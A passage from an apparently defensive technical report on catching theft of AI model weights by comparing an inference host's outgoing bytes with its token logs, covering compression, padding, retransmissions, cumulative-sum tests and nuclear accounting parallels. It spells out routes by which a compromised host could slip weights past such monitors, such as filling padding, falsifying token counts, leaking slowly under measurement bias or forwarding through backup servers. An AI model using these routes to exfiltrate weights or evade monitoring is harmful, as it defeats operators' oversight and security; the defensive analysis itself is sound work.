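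The 25-byte figure changes with how well the content compresses. Repetitive code shrinks more than a list of unusual names, and an identifier must be sent almost in full the first time it appears in a reply. Encrypted reasoning hardly shrinks at all, because random-looking data has no patterns for compression to exploit. Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* describes it as a random-looking string whose length depends on how much reasoning the model does. If the service writes that string in the usual 64-character alphabet, compression can remove at most about a quarter of its length, which is the space the alphabet wastes.

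The timing of flushes also changes the byte count. A compressor shrinks data more when it can collect a lot before producing output, but a streaming server has to flush, or send out, each event promptly so that the customer can read it. Each flush also adds a few bytes. Flushing after every fifth event instead produces a smaller total for the same text and wrappers.

If the operator expects 219.5 GB of uncompressed payload a day but the host compresses it to 21.6 GB, an attacker could send 198 GB of weights a day without exceeding the expected total, enough to steal a 1 TB model in about five days. An attacker who controls the host could turn compression on to create this gap. If the attacker has already compressed the weights, the host's compression won't shrink them much further.

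The simplest solution is to compress responses at the gateway instead of on the host. The gateway can accept only uncompressed responses from the inference server and compress them before forwarding them to customers. This uses more bandwidth inside the data centre, but the operator can predict the length that the meter records. If the host has to compress, a trusted machine can repeat the compression with the same software version, settings and flush points, and should get the same number of bytes. This requires a log of every flush. Encryption with TLS 1.3 adds no uncertainty of this kind, because that version dropped the compression feature that earlier versions had.

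### What packet sizes reveal

TLS hides the contents of a message but not its length. With the usual ciphers, encryption adds a constant amount to the length, so an eavesdropper can still work out how much data a packet holds.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used encrypted traffic to reconstruct replies from chatbots including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. When a service sends one token at a time, the packet sizes reveal the number of characters in each token. The researchers trained a language model to infer likely sentences from these sequences of lengths, using other sentences in the reply as context. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's replies and identified the topic of 55%.

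In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried a simpler task on 28 models. They asked 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. For Mistral Large, the best classifier using only sizes scored 100% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while the best using only timing scored 64%.

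This is bad for customers' privacy but encouraging for anyone who wants to predict bytes from tokens. An eavesdropper without the key or the log could recover a token's exact length in characters, which would be impossible if the rest of the packet varied unpredictably. An operator who has the log and knows the format should be able to predict the packet's size at least as accurately.

The evidence is strongest for services that send each token separately. McDonald and Bar Or estimated about one token per event for the OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI models they tested. Their estimates were higher for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models (4.4), Claude 3 Haiku (6), Gemini 2.5 Pro (17.7) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (55). If the example host put 55 tokens in each event, its daily count would fall from 299 GB to about 9 GB.

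### Padding that an operator can account for

Some providers responded to these attacks by adding random padding. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced a defence for its AI services after learning of the first attack. According to McDonald and Bar Or, this defence adds a field containing a random-length string to each streamed token, and OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a similar method after the second attack. Mistral and xAI also deployed fixes in 2025, while some other providers declined to act or never replied.

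OpenAI now pads streamed events by default. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, customers can switch the padding off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. Two customers could therefore receive the same text in the same number of events but different numbers of bytes, so the operator needs to record which setting each request used.

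In tests on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini service, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or thought this probably made the attack impractical with current techniques, though the timing and total size of a reply still leaked some information.

Suppose the example host pads each event with a field named "obfuscation" that contains between 0 and 15 random letters and digits. The field name and punctuation take up 17 bytes and the string averages 7.5, so the padding adds about 21 GB a day. If the lengths are truly random, they add almost no uncertainty to the byte balance, because long and short strings cancel out over 864 million events. The daily total would typically vary by only about 0.1 MB.

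The contents of the padding are a bigger problem because an attacker could replace them with stolen data of the same length, as with the identifiers in the wrapper. The padding in this example could carry about 4.8 GB a day, enough to steal a 62.5 GB compressed model in about 13 days.

Padding with fixed contents closes most of that gap. TLS 1.3's own padding consists entirely of zeros inside the encrypted record. The receiver finds the end of the message by scanning backwards past the zeros, so an attacker who put other data there would corrupt the message, and a gateway that decrypts the record can detect this. The choice of padding length can still carry information. With 16 possible lengths, each event could carry four bits, which adds up to 432 MB a day across the host.

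An operator can remove that freedom in either of two ways:

- **Recorded lengths.** A trusted system supplies the seed for the random lengths, much as it would supply the seed for picking tokens. The host logs each length, and a separate machine checks it against the seed. The lengths look random to an eavesdropper, but the operator knows the correct total to the byte.
- **Fixed sizes.** The host pads every ordinary event to the same size, say 270 bytes before encryption. An eavesdropper can no longer distinguish short tokens from long ones, and the operator can multiply 270 by the number of events. This would add about 14 GB a day, less than the random padding in the example. An event with unusually long text would move up to the next permitted size.

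The operator could also have the gateway add the padding. Both research teams were concerned with someone watching the connection between the customer and the service, so the link from the inference server doesn't need padding, and the meter there could measure unpadded events. But this would expose the replies to an eavesdropper inside the data centre. Fixed-size padding on the host would at least hinder that eavesdropper.

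McDonald and Bar Or also simulated another defence, sending fake packets among the real ones, which typically doubled or tripled the traffic. On the example host, that could mean 300 GB or more of fake data a day, and an attacker could fill the fake packets with weights unless the gateway created them. Sending tokens in batches also improves privacy, but it reduces the wrappers and headers to account for. In their simulations, batches of at least five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models, although GPT-4o mini remained vulnerable.

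### Lost packets

When a packet goes missing, TCP sends the same data again. The network counter records both copies if it sits before the point of loss, but the server generated and emitted the tokens only once. Retransmission therefore creates a surplus, whose size depends heavily on the network:

| Network | Measured rate | Effect on 299 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Connections at the edges of six large sites, 2011 | 1–2% retransmitted in about a quarter of traces, over 2% in another quarter | 3–6 GB, or more |
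| Live video over the public internet, 2025 | 2–5% of packets lost over a day | 6–15 GB |
| A case on a high-speed network, 2025 | 0.0046% of packets lost | 14 MB |

The first row comes from *A comparative study of aggregate TCP retransmission rates* (2011), which found rates of 1% even at some sites with fast, lightly used links. The second comes from *AutoRec* (2025), which measured the share of packets lost. This is close to the share that a server resends but not identical, because a considerable portion of connections had packets that needed more than ten attempts. The third comes from *End-to-End Data Movement*, which also lists rates between one lost frame in ten million and one in ten billion.

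None of these figures comes from chatbot traffic, but the gap between public and private networks is large enough to matter. A gateway normally ends the customer's connection and uses a separate one to reach the inference server. If a packet is lost on its way to a customer in Brazil, the gateway resends it and the inference server does nothing. A meter between the server and the gateway therefore counts only packets resent because of losses inside the data centre, which should be tiny. For a meter on the line out of the building, retransmissions alone could use up a 5% margin.

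A probe that reads TCP headers can separate retransmitted bytes from the originals. TCP numbers every byte in a connection, so a repeated range of numbers indicates a retransmission. The numbering restarts after about 4 GB, which the probe has to allow for on long connections. It should also check that the second copy matches the first, because an attacker could send new data under numbers already used. QUIC, the newer protocol that carried the live video, encrypts its packet numbers, so an outside probe can't identify retransmissions in the same way.

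### Retries and abandoned requests

TCP repeats packets without the serving software's involvement. Customers' programs, gateways and inference servers can also repeat whole requests or parts of replies, with different effects on the two counts:

| What happens | Bytes from the inference servers | Emitted tokens | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP resends a packet | Counted twice | Counted once | Surplus |
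| The customer reconnects and repeats the request | Counted twice | Counted twice | None, if the log keeps both |
| The server replays part of a stream | Repeated part counted twice | Counted once | Surplus |
| The gateway replays part of a stream | Counted once | Counted once | None at the server, surplus on the outer line |
| The gateway moves the request to another server | Overlap counted twice across the fleet | Overlap counted twice across the fleet | None on either server |
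| The customer abandons the request | Counted once, up to the break | Possibly too many or too few | Surplus or deficit |

A customer's program often repeats a request after a network error. The model then generates a second reply, probably in different words, and both replies are real traffic. The network bytes and token counts stop matching only if the token log merges the two replies to avoid charging the customer twice. For a 500-token reply from the example host, the byte total calculated from the log would then be 127,000 bytes too low.

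Some services can resume a broken stream instead. If the customer's connection drops after event 300 and the server restarts from event 250 to be safe, it sends 50 events, or 12,700 bytes of payload, twice, although the model has generated nothing new. If the log contains every piece the server sends, including replays, the operator can add these bytes to the expected total. The server also needs a limit on how much it may replay, since an attacker could otherwise explain almost any surplus as a resumed stream.

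Failover is harder to track across several machines. If one server sends 200 tokens and then stops responding, the gateway might pass the request to a second server, which sends a complete reply of 500 tokens. Each server's bytes match the tokens it emitted, for a total of 700 tokens. But the customer's bill may show only 500, and an operator who compared the bytes sent with the bill would find 50,800 bytes unexplained. A crash can cause a similar error by destroying the first server's token log.

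Abandoned requests don't repeat any data, but the server may generate tokens for a moment without sending them, or it may send bytes without a final usage figure. Complete streams may also lack that figure, since LangChain's *ChatCompletionStreamOptions*, documentation for a popular programming library, lists it as optional.

Even a log of individual pieces can be slightly wrong, because serving software usually records a piece as sent when it hands the data to the operating system, which may still be holding some of it when the connection closes. If 3% of the example host's 1.7 million daily replies ended with 10 kilobytes unsent, the log would overstate egress by about 500 MB. The operator can correct the log by using TCP acknowledgements to determine how much of the data reached the gateway.

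### Acknowledgements, handshakes and health checks

An inference server also sends bytes when it receives a prompt, because TCP requires the receiver to acknowledge data. According to an IETF draft on acknowledgement rates, receivers commonly wait for two full-sized packets before replying. If the server has no other data to send, the acknowledgement is a 70-byte packet containing only headers.

Acknowledgements can add noticeably to egress. At the twenty-to-one ratio of incoming to outgoing data in the tally of AI safety workers, the example host would receive about 69 GB of prompts for its 3.5 GB of text. One acknowledgement for every two ordinary packets would add 1.7 GB of egress a day, and one for every packet would add 3.3 GB. The packet-count method removes all of this, because it subtracts 70 bytes per packet and each acknowledgement is a 70-byte packet.

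Opening an encrypted connection with a full TLS handshake adds data, because the server sends its settings, its certificate, a signature and a closing message. If these took 4,000 bytes and the gateway opened a new connection for each of the 1.7 million replies, they would add 6.9 GB a day. Reusing connections removes almost all of this. A program that reconnects can also resume an earlier session, so the server doesn't have to resend its certificate or signature. The operator should count handshakes separately, because a sudden rise in them would otherwise look like extra payload.

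Health checks, which tell the gateway whether a server is working, are usually small and regular. A 500-byte response every five seconds adds less than 9 MB a day. Some checks send the model a short prompt to confirm it can still generate text. These produce bytes and emitted tokens but no bill, so the operator has to include them in the token log.

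## How small a leak the comparison can reveal

No operator can predict a host's traffic perfectly, and an attacker can hide stolen data in the prediction error. Rinberg and colleagues point out that under any detection scheme, an attacker either gets caught or leaks data slowly enough to go unnoticed. The error in the byte balance sets the maximum speed of an unnoticed leak. Reconciliation protects the weights only if stealing them at that speed takes longer than the operator needs it to.

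### Random error and bias

Random error differs from one request to the next. The log might miss a few bytes of one reply and count a few too many in another. These errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of requests, and a hundred times as many requests produce only ten times the total error.

Bias pushes every prediction in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel and their total grows in proportion to the traffic. The bias might come from a field that the operator left out of the wrapper formula, or from an outdated average of bytes per token.

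The smallest leak that the operator can expect to detect is roughly:

detectable leak ≈ z·s·√N + |b|·B

- N is the number of requests in the period.
- s is the typical random error per request in bytes (its standard deviation).
- z is the number of standard deviations by which the total has to be off before the operator treats the surplus as real. A higher z means fewer false alarms and a larger undetected leak.
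- b is the largest bias that the operator can't rule out, as a fraction of the traffic. The bars mean that its direction doesn't matter.
- B is the expected number of bytes in the period.

Suppose the example host sends its 864 million daily tokens in a million replies, with a random error of 100 bytes each. The random error for the day is 100 × √1,000,000 bytes, or 100 kilobytes (KB). Even at z = 4, a thief could hide only 400 KB a day in this error and would need almost 7,000 years to steal 1 TB.

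A 0.1% bias on 219.5 GB a day is 219.5 MB, about two thousand times the random error. A thief who controlled only this host could hide that much each day and would need twelve and a half years to copy the weights. Most operators would probably accept that risk.

### A tolerance for the whole fleet

At the same 0.1%, 1,000 such hosts could together hide 219.5 GB a day. An attacker who controlled them all could steal the 1 TB model in under five days, or in about seven hours after compressing it sixteenfold. Hosts in a fleet usually run the same software, so a field missing from the formula is missing for all of them, and the errors add up. If each host's bias were independent, the errors would partly cancel and the fleet's total would be off by only about 7 GB a day.

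Now suppose the hosts send the gateway only token IDs, at four bytes each, and the gateway converts them to text and adds the wrapper. Each host's payload falls to 3.5 GB a day, and a 0.1% bias falls to 3.5 MB. An attacker using every host in the fleet would then need about 290 days to steal the model, or 18 days if they compressed it.

| What the operator adds up over a day | Requests | Random error | 0.1% bias, 254 bytes per token | 0.1% bias, 4 bytes per token |
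|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 1 | 100 bytes | 220 bytes | 3.5 bytes |
| One customer | 1,000 | 3.2 KB | 220 KB | 3.5 KB |
| One host | 1 million | 100 KB | 219.5 MB | 3.5 MB |
| The fleet | 1 billion | 3.2 MB | 219.5 GB | 3.5 GB |

Operators should therefore set a limit on undetected leakage for the whole fleet, then divide it among the hosts. If stealing 1 TB has to take at least two years, the limit is 1.4 GB a day for the fleet, or 1.4 MB per host. To enforce it, the operator would have to predict each host's traffic to within 0.0006% in the format with wrappers, or 0.04% with bare token numbers.

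The leaner format cuts the bias by a factor of more than 60. A statistical test can't reduce the bias because it can't distinguish a constant bias from a constant leak. Token numbers also make traffic size easier to predict, since each takes four bytes in any language. The gateway can reject any number outside the vocabulary, which stops an attacker from hiding data in the spare bits.

These figures leave out packet headers. If the host sent each token number in its own packet, headers would bring its total back up to 83 GB a day. The host should therefore send tokens in batches, or the operator should subtract the headers exactly. Sending less also lets the operator lower the fixed limit on egress.

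### The same problem with plutonium

Plants that process nuclear material have done this kind of accounting for decades. Inspectors take what entered an area, subtract what left and any increase in the stock inside, and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), the manual for a program that tests such accounting systems, splits measurement error into the same two parts, random and systematic. Repeated measurements reduce the random part, but the systematic part, such as the error from a badly calibrated scale, stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument.

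Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives a formula that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once used for the smallest loss it could expect to detect:

detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

This has the same form as the bias term, because the error grows in proportion to the amount of material. The number 3.29 is twice 1.645. An alarm set at 1.645 standard deviations above zero goes off in 5% of balances when nothing is missing, and a loss must be 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold for inspectors to catch it 95% of the time.

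For the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, with a 1% error and one stocktaking a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg, about 0.1% of what the plant handled in a year. By that measure, detecting a 1 TB leak from the example fleet is harder, because 1 TB is only about 0.001% of the fleet's yearly payload. With bare token numbers, the share rises to 0.08%, close to the plutonium case.

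The operator of an inference service has a big advantage because network equipment counts bytes, and Shoman notes that counting is the only completely accurate form of measurement. Apart from faults such as lost records, the error lies in the predicted figure, and exact re-serialisation can in principle remove it. The operator's disadvantage is that a stocktaking would not reveal a theft, because a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place.

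### Two tests on nine days of surpluses

Suppose the operator has removed the bias, so that only the random error of 100 KB a day remains. On day 5, an attacker begins leaking about 150 KB a day from every host in the fleet. At that rate, the attacker would need about 14 months to extract the compressed 62.5 GB model.

A threshold test checks each day separately. The operator picks a limit, here 300 KB or three standard deviations, and raises an alarm whenever a day's surplus exceeds it.

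A cumulative-sum test, or Page's test, carries evidence forward:

1. It starts with a score of zero.
2. Each day, it adds that day's surplus to the score and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. The allowance keeps ordinary errors from building up.
3. If the score would fall below zero, the test resets it to zero, so a long run of quiet days can't offset a later leak.
4. It raises an alarm when the score passes a limit, h.

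With k at 50 KB and h at 500 KB, one host's record might look like this:

| Day | Surplus (KB) | Over the 300 KB threshold? | Cumulative score (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | No | 10 |
| 2 | −90 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | No | 0 |
| 4 | −40 | No | 0 |
| 5 | 170 | No | 120 |
| 6 | 90 | No | 160 |
| 7 | 240 | No | 350 |
| 8 | 130 | No | 430 |
| 9 | 200 | No | 580 (alarm) |

The threshold test never raises an alarm, but the cumulative test raises one on the fifth day of the leak, after about 750 KB has left the host.

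The university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommend setting k to half the daily shift the operator wants to detect. Here k is half a standard deviation, the common default, which targets a leak of one standard deviation, or 100 KB a day. If the daily errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the cumulative test takes about 10 days on average to catch a leak of that size, and the threshold test takes about 44. Each test raises a false alarm on a given host about once every two to two and a half years.

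The threshold test does better against sudden leaks. It would almost always catch a 500 KB leak on the first day, while the cumulative test would often need a second day. Shoman suggests running two cumulative tests on the same figures, one with a small k for slow leaks and one with a large k for sudden ones.

Neither test can correct for bias in the formula. If the formula underestimates traffic by 219.5 MB every day, the cumulative score passes 500 KB within minutes and the alarm never stops. To prevent this, the operator has to raise k above any bias they can't rule out, but then a leak smaller than k never accumulates in the score.

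### Host, customer or fleet

The operator must also decide which requests to add together. Rinberg and colleagues argue that no single grouping is right, because an attacker might concentrate the leak in one user's replies, spread it over many users, or send it all from one piece of hardware.

Suppose the bias has been removed and an attacker sends 50 KB a day to one customer who makes 1,000 requests. This shifts the host's total by half a standard deviation, too little to notice, but shifts the customer's own total by about 16. If the attacker instead leaks 50 KB from each of the 1,000 hosts, every host looks normal, but the fleet's total is off by 50 MB, again about 16 standard deviations.

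Nuclear accountants reached a similar conclusion about spread-out losses. According to Shoman, Avenhaus and Jaech showed that the best test for a slow loss with an unknown pattern is a single balance over the whole period and the whole area. Splitting the balance into months or rooms never improves the chance of detection for a given rate of false alarms, and may reduce it. The result doesn't apply to abrupt losses. Smaller balances still help investigators find where and when a loss happened.

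An operator can keep all three totals, but each additional test adds false alarms. The per-customer total is the easiest to evade. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker creates many fake accounts and rotates among them to imitate normal use, which keeps the amount sent to any one account small.

Comparing hosts with one another removes the bias they share. If 999 hosts have a surplus of 0.10% and one has 0.15%, that host is sending an extra 110 MB a day, and the operator can see this without knowing what causes the 0.10%. An attacker who controls every host can avoid standing out by leaking the same share from each.

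### The cost of false alarms

Someone has to look into every alarm. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) warns that even a low false-alarm rate overwhelms analysts when the volume of traffic is large. With normally distributed errors and z = 4, an honest check goes wrong about once in 32,000 times. The number of false alarms then depends on how often the operator checks:

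| Check on the 1,000-host fleet | Checks a day | False alarms at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each host once a day | 1,000 | 1 a month |
| Each host once a minute | 1.44 million | 46 a day |
| Each reply | 1 billion | 32,000 a day |

Raising z to 6 would cut the last figure to about one a day, and the smallest detectable leak per reply would grow only from 400 to 600 bytes. But real errors tend to include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate on honest traffic.

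Published measurements come from other kinds of traffic. *Malicious Overtones* (2019) cites earlier work that ranked the machines on a network by outgoing bytes, connections and outside addresses contacted. The ranking reliably detected thefts above 500 Mb a day. If "Mb" means megabits, that threshold is 62.5 MB a day, and a thief taking just under that much from each of 1,000 hosts would need about 16 days to steal 1 TB.

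Detectors can be far more sensitive where honest traffic is small. Attackers sometimes smuggle data out through DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses, by hiding it in the names they look up. Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai (2023), in *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*, estimated how much distinct information went to each domain and raised an alert when the estimate exceeded a fixed threshold. On real traffic, their method detected leaks as slow as 0.7 bytes a second, or 60 KB a day, with a false-positive rate below 0.004. Ordinary lookups carry little information, so a small leak stands out, much as it would on a host that sent only token numbers.

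Attacks are harder to detect on larger networks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested detection systems on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure and counted only the attacks found within ten false alarms a day. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks found by one system fell from 62% to 32%. The share fell because there was ten times as much legitimate activity per attack that could distract analysts, not because the system lacked computing power.

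Canale's systems at first missed thefts that showed up only as unusual volume in a single log. Adding a baseline for each user, table and hour of the day caught 29 of 39 such cases with no extra false alarms, although Canale designed this fix after seeing that the systems had missed them. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 surges in data copying. A token-based forecast of customer traffic doesn't need to be adjusted for the hour, but the allowance for backups and monitoring does.

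The acceptable rate of false alarms is partly a matter of judgement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lyman thought the IAEA's 5% rate was too low, and compared a higher rate to the extra airport searches that travellers had come to accept. But investigating an alarm can be slow and expensive. At a Japanese fuel plant, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, and the suspected cause was powder stuck inside the equipment. Reducing the gap to less than 10 kg took more than two years after it became public and cost $100 million.

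### Learning from compromised traffic

The simplest way to remove a bias is to measure the average surplus for a few weeks and subtract it. This works only if nobody is stealing data during those weeks. If an attacker is already sending 5.5 GB a day from the example host, the measured average rises from 254 to about 260 bytes per token, and the corrected surplus stays at zero for as long as the leak continues. The theft would first show up as a deficit of 5.5 GB a day once the attacker stopped.

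A baseline that updates itself has a similar weakness. Suppose the operator recalculates it every month and tolerates a 0.1% surplus. An attacker who adds another 0.1% each month never triggers an alarm, and after a year each host is leaking 2.6 GB a day.

*Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) trained its detector on only the first day of traffic, and two days later the detector was wrongly flagging at most one new domain a day. That false-alarm rate is good, but it doesn't show whether the detector would catch a leak that was already under way on the first day.

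Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state this condition for their token monitor. They calibrate the monitor while the server is known to be clean, and their limit on false alarms applies to deviations that begin afterwards. Each new calibration therefore needs another clean period.

An operator can avoid most of this by calculating the expected bytes from the response format instead of from past traffic. The operator can measure anything the format doesn't determine by sending known requests to a freshly installed host before connecting it to customers.

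### Three speeds of leak

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by speed. A fast leak finishes before anyone can respond, an intermediate one takes days or weeks, and a slow one takes months or years. The operator needs a different comparison for each:

| Speed of leak | Each reply, before release | Every hour | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Can stop it | Too late | Too late |
| Days or weeks | Often too little per reply to notice | Can catch it if it exceeds the bias | Can catch it, up to a day later |
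| Months or years | Only with exact prediction | Only with running totals and almost no bias | Only with running totals and almost no bias |

In the fast-leak example, an attacker with 10,000 servers needs to send only 100 MB from each to steal a 1 TB model. If the limit is twice the average rate, servers like the example host could send that much before the first one-minute comparison ended. Only a check that holds data back can stop such a theft. If the attacker pads ordinary replies, sending 100 MB in a minute adds about 144 KB to each reply, which a gateway checking every reply would detect immediately. A fixed limit on the data centre's total egress would also slow the theft.

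Now suppose the attacker takes ten days and uses the 1,000-host fleet. Each host leaks 100 MB a day, or 100 bytes per reply, which is no more than the normal random error. In the format with wrappers, the daily total doesn't reveal the leak either, because 100 MB is less than half of the 0.1% bias. With bare token numbers, each host leaks 4.2 MB in the first hour and the bias is only about 144 KB, so an hourly comparison would detect the theft after about 4.2 GB had left the fleet, less than half a percent of the model.

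A thief who takes a year to copy the weights needs to send only 2.7 MB a day from each host, which is less than the bias even with bare token numbers. The stolen model might be out of date by then, but at the same rate the thief could send a compressed 62.5 GB copy in about three weeks.

If exact re-serialisation removes the bias, the operator can catch even a thief who takes a year to send out a compressed model. The theft adds 171 KB a day to each host's traffic, which a cumulative test would probably detect within a week. Across the fleet it adds 171 MB a day, more than 50 times the random error, so the fleet's total would reveal it on the first day.

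Slow losses can still go unnoticed if nobody examines the running total. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. According to Lyman, the first warning came from the accounting staff rather than the safety instruments, several of which weren't working.

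## Where the two counts must be taken to be trustworthy

All these estimates of the smallest detectable leak assume that both counts are true. An attacker who controls the inference server has a reason to falsify them, and needs to falsify only one to hide a leak.

Suppose the example host sends 20 GB of weights in a day on top of its genuine replies. With true counts, the balance shows a surplus of 20 GB. The attacker can make it disappear from either side:

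| | Measured payload | Tokens in the log | Expected payload | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both counts true | 239.5 GB | 864 million | 219.5 GB | 20 GB |
| Host under-reports bytes | 219.5 GB | 864 million | 219.5 GB | None |
| Host over-reports tokens | 239.5 GB | 943 million | 239.5 GB | None |

In the last row, every network figure is correct. The attacker has only added 79 million tokens to the log, and at 254 bytes each they account for the traffic used to send the weights.

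The extra tokens might show up on customers' bills. Spread over 1.7 million replies, they would add about 46 tokens to a 500-token reply, and some customers might complain. An accomplice wouldn't complain, and could pay for enough false tokens to hide the theft of a 1 TB model for about $39,000, at Claude Sonnet 5's price of $10 per million output tokens.

The host must not control the byte count, the token count, the matching of responses to requests, or the alert. If the host did the matching, an attacker who controlled it could label a response full of weights as a health check or a resumed stream. If the alert passed through software on the host, the attacker could delete it. An operator can still collect the host's own figures, as long as something outside the host checks them.

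### Places to count bytes

An operator can count bytes at seven points between the model and the internet:

| Where | What a compromised host can alter | Traffic in the count | Can it read encrypted replies? | What else the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving process | The whole figure | Its own responses only | Yes | Nothing |
| Operating system | The whole figure | Everything the host sends through its ports | Yes, with the host's keys | Nothing |
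| Network card with its own processor | Nothing, if the card is set up to distrust the host | Everything sent through that card | Not without keys | The card's software |
| Switch port | Nothing | Everything sent through that port | No | The switch or its management account |
| Optical splitter with a meter | Nothing | Everything on that fibre | No | The meter |
| Gateway | Any token figures in its responses, but not the byte count | Replies from many hosts, but nothing that bypasses the gateway | Yes | The gateway |
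| Building edge | Nothing | Every host, the gateway's own additions, staff traffic | No | The edge equipment |

The host's own byte count is useful as a cross-check on an outside meter. If the host's total is 20 GB lower than the meter's, after allowing for the checksums that Linux doesn't count, either a counter is faulty or someone has tampered with the host.

A network card with its own processor sits inside the server but runs separate software, so how well it is protected from the server, or host, depends on its settings. NVIDIA's *BlueField Modes of Operation* describes three modes for the BlueField family of cards. In NIC mode, the card's processor cores are inactive. In DPU mode, the default on some versions, the cores manage the traffic but the host is still trusted. The third mode, Zero Trust, can stop the host from taking ownership of the network port, reading the hardware counters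 or installing new firmware on the card, according to NVIDIA. The operator can apply these restrictions individually, so someone has to check that all of them are on.

A switch port is easier to trust because the switch is a separate machine. But a switch also runs software, and administrators log in to it remotely. An attacker who has taken over a fleet of servers may also have stolen the administrators' passwords for the switch.

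An optical splitter is a passive device that sends part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre, where a meter can read the same packets. The splitter has no software to attack, and the meter doesn't need a connection back to the host's network. This setup can only monitor traffic, so stopping a leak requires another device.

The gateway is the only separate machine in the table that normally reads the replies. But it counts only what the host sends to it, so if the host can open a connection to any other address, the gateway's count won't include any data sent there.

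A meter at the building edge would catch that connection, along with weights that the host passed to another machine first. But by then the gateway has repackaged the replies and retransmissions to customers have inflated the byte count, so a meter there works well for enforcing a fixed limit on outgoing bytes but poorly for comparing them closely with token counts.

### The first link out of the host

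The two counts can be compared most accurately on the first link out of the host that holds the weights. Everything on that link comes from one machine, nothing has repackaged it yet, and a short private connection loses few packets. If there is a surplus of bytes, the operator also knows which machine to inspect.

The "first link" has to include every cable, because servers often have a separate network port for remote repairs, and a meter on the main fibre would miss anything sent through that port.

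The link also carries internal traffic, which can be far larger than the replies. Suppose a model runs on two machines, and for every token the first sends the second 8,192 numbers of two bytes each. At 864 million tokens a day, this traffic is 14.2 TB, about 65 times the payload sent to customers. Copying out a whole 1 TB model in a day would add only 7% to it.

The operator therefore has to separate the traffic by destination:

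- Traffic to the gateway goes into the balance with tokens.
- Traffic to the other machines that run the same copy of the model gets its own count.
- Traffic to each approved service, such as monitoring, gets a small allowance.
- The network blocks everything else.

A meter can tell internal traffic from external traffic without decrypting anything, because TLS leaves the destination address readable. A compromised host can write any address on a packet, but the network delivers the packet to that address, so the host can't send data to an outside machine while labelling it as internal.

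The inference host can send weights to an internal machine that forwards them outside the network. A backup server might accept 1 TB from the host as ordinary internal traffic and upload it overnight with the other backups. Every machine that can receive data from the host must therefore have either its own outgoing meter or no route out of the network.

### Token counts that don't come from the host

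A gateway's token count may not be independent, because gateways often copy the host's figure. Envoy AI Gateway's *Usage-based Rate Limiting* explains that the software extracts token usage from the model's response and uses it to enforce customers' quotas. API7's *Usage reporting* describes another gateway that stores reported counts without checking them against each other, and substitutes its own estimate only where a count is missing or zero. Envoy keeps the reported total beside the sum of its parts, so an operator can spot figures that don't add up, but this check would miss a false report that is internally consistent.

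The gateway can get a more reliable count by discarding the wrapper and running the delivered text through the tokenizer itself. This would immediately reveal the 79 million false tokens in the example, because no text accompanied them.

The gateway's recount can't show that the model wrote the text. If an attacker writes the weights out as letters and digits and adds them to the replies, the gateway counts those characters as tokens and raises the expected byte count to match. The recount can still catch data sent outside the text, such as padding in the wrapper or traffic on a separate connection.

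Hardware speed limits how much extra text the host can claim. At the 2,000 tokens a second per GPU that Cankaya and colleagues assumed, a host with eight GPUs can generate at most 16,000 tokens a second, or 1.38 billion a day. The false total of 943 million is well under that. At 254 bytes per token, a host that claimed its unused capacity as text could hide 132 GB a day, enough to steal a 1 TB model in under eight days. The limit is loose, but the operator can calculate it from a benchmark on a clean machine, so it doesn't depend on anything the host reports.

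Customers' records of what they received are also outside the host's control. If honest customers reported their totals, the operator could detect padding spread across everyone's replies. The operator could also run test accounts that look like ordinary customers and record every byte they receive. Neither method would detect extra data sent only to an accomplice.

Of these checks, only inference verification (sampled re-execution) tests whether the model would have written the text, but it misses anything outside the log.

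### Evidence from research on overcharging

Most research on false token counts concerns billing, where a dishonest company overstates its token counts to earn more and the customer sees little besides the answer and the bill. An operator who relies on a compromised host for token counts is in much the same position as that customer, and the false count is again too high.

The simplest way to overstate a token count works because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of "Damascus", which a model might generate as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A company could instead report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

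Publishing the model's token probabilities would make such claims riskier, because a model is unlikely to split a common word so finely. The researchers proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a simple shortcut worked well enough. It splits a few tokens and reports the result only if the model could have produced it. With a small Llama model set to produce more varied wording, the overcharge reached 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how many unlikely tokens the sampling rules excluded.

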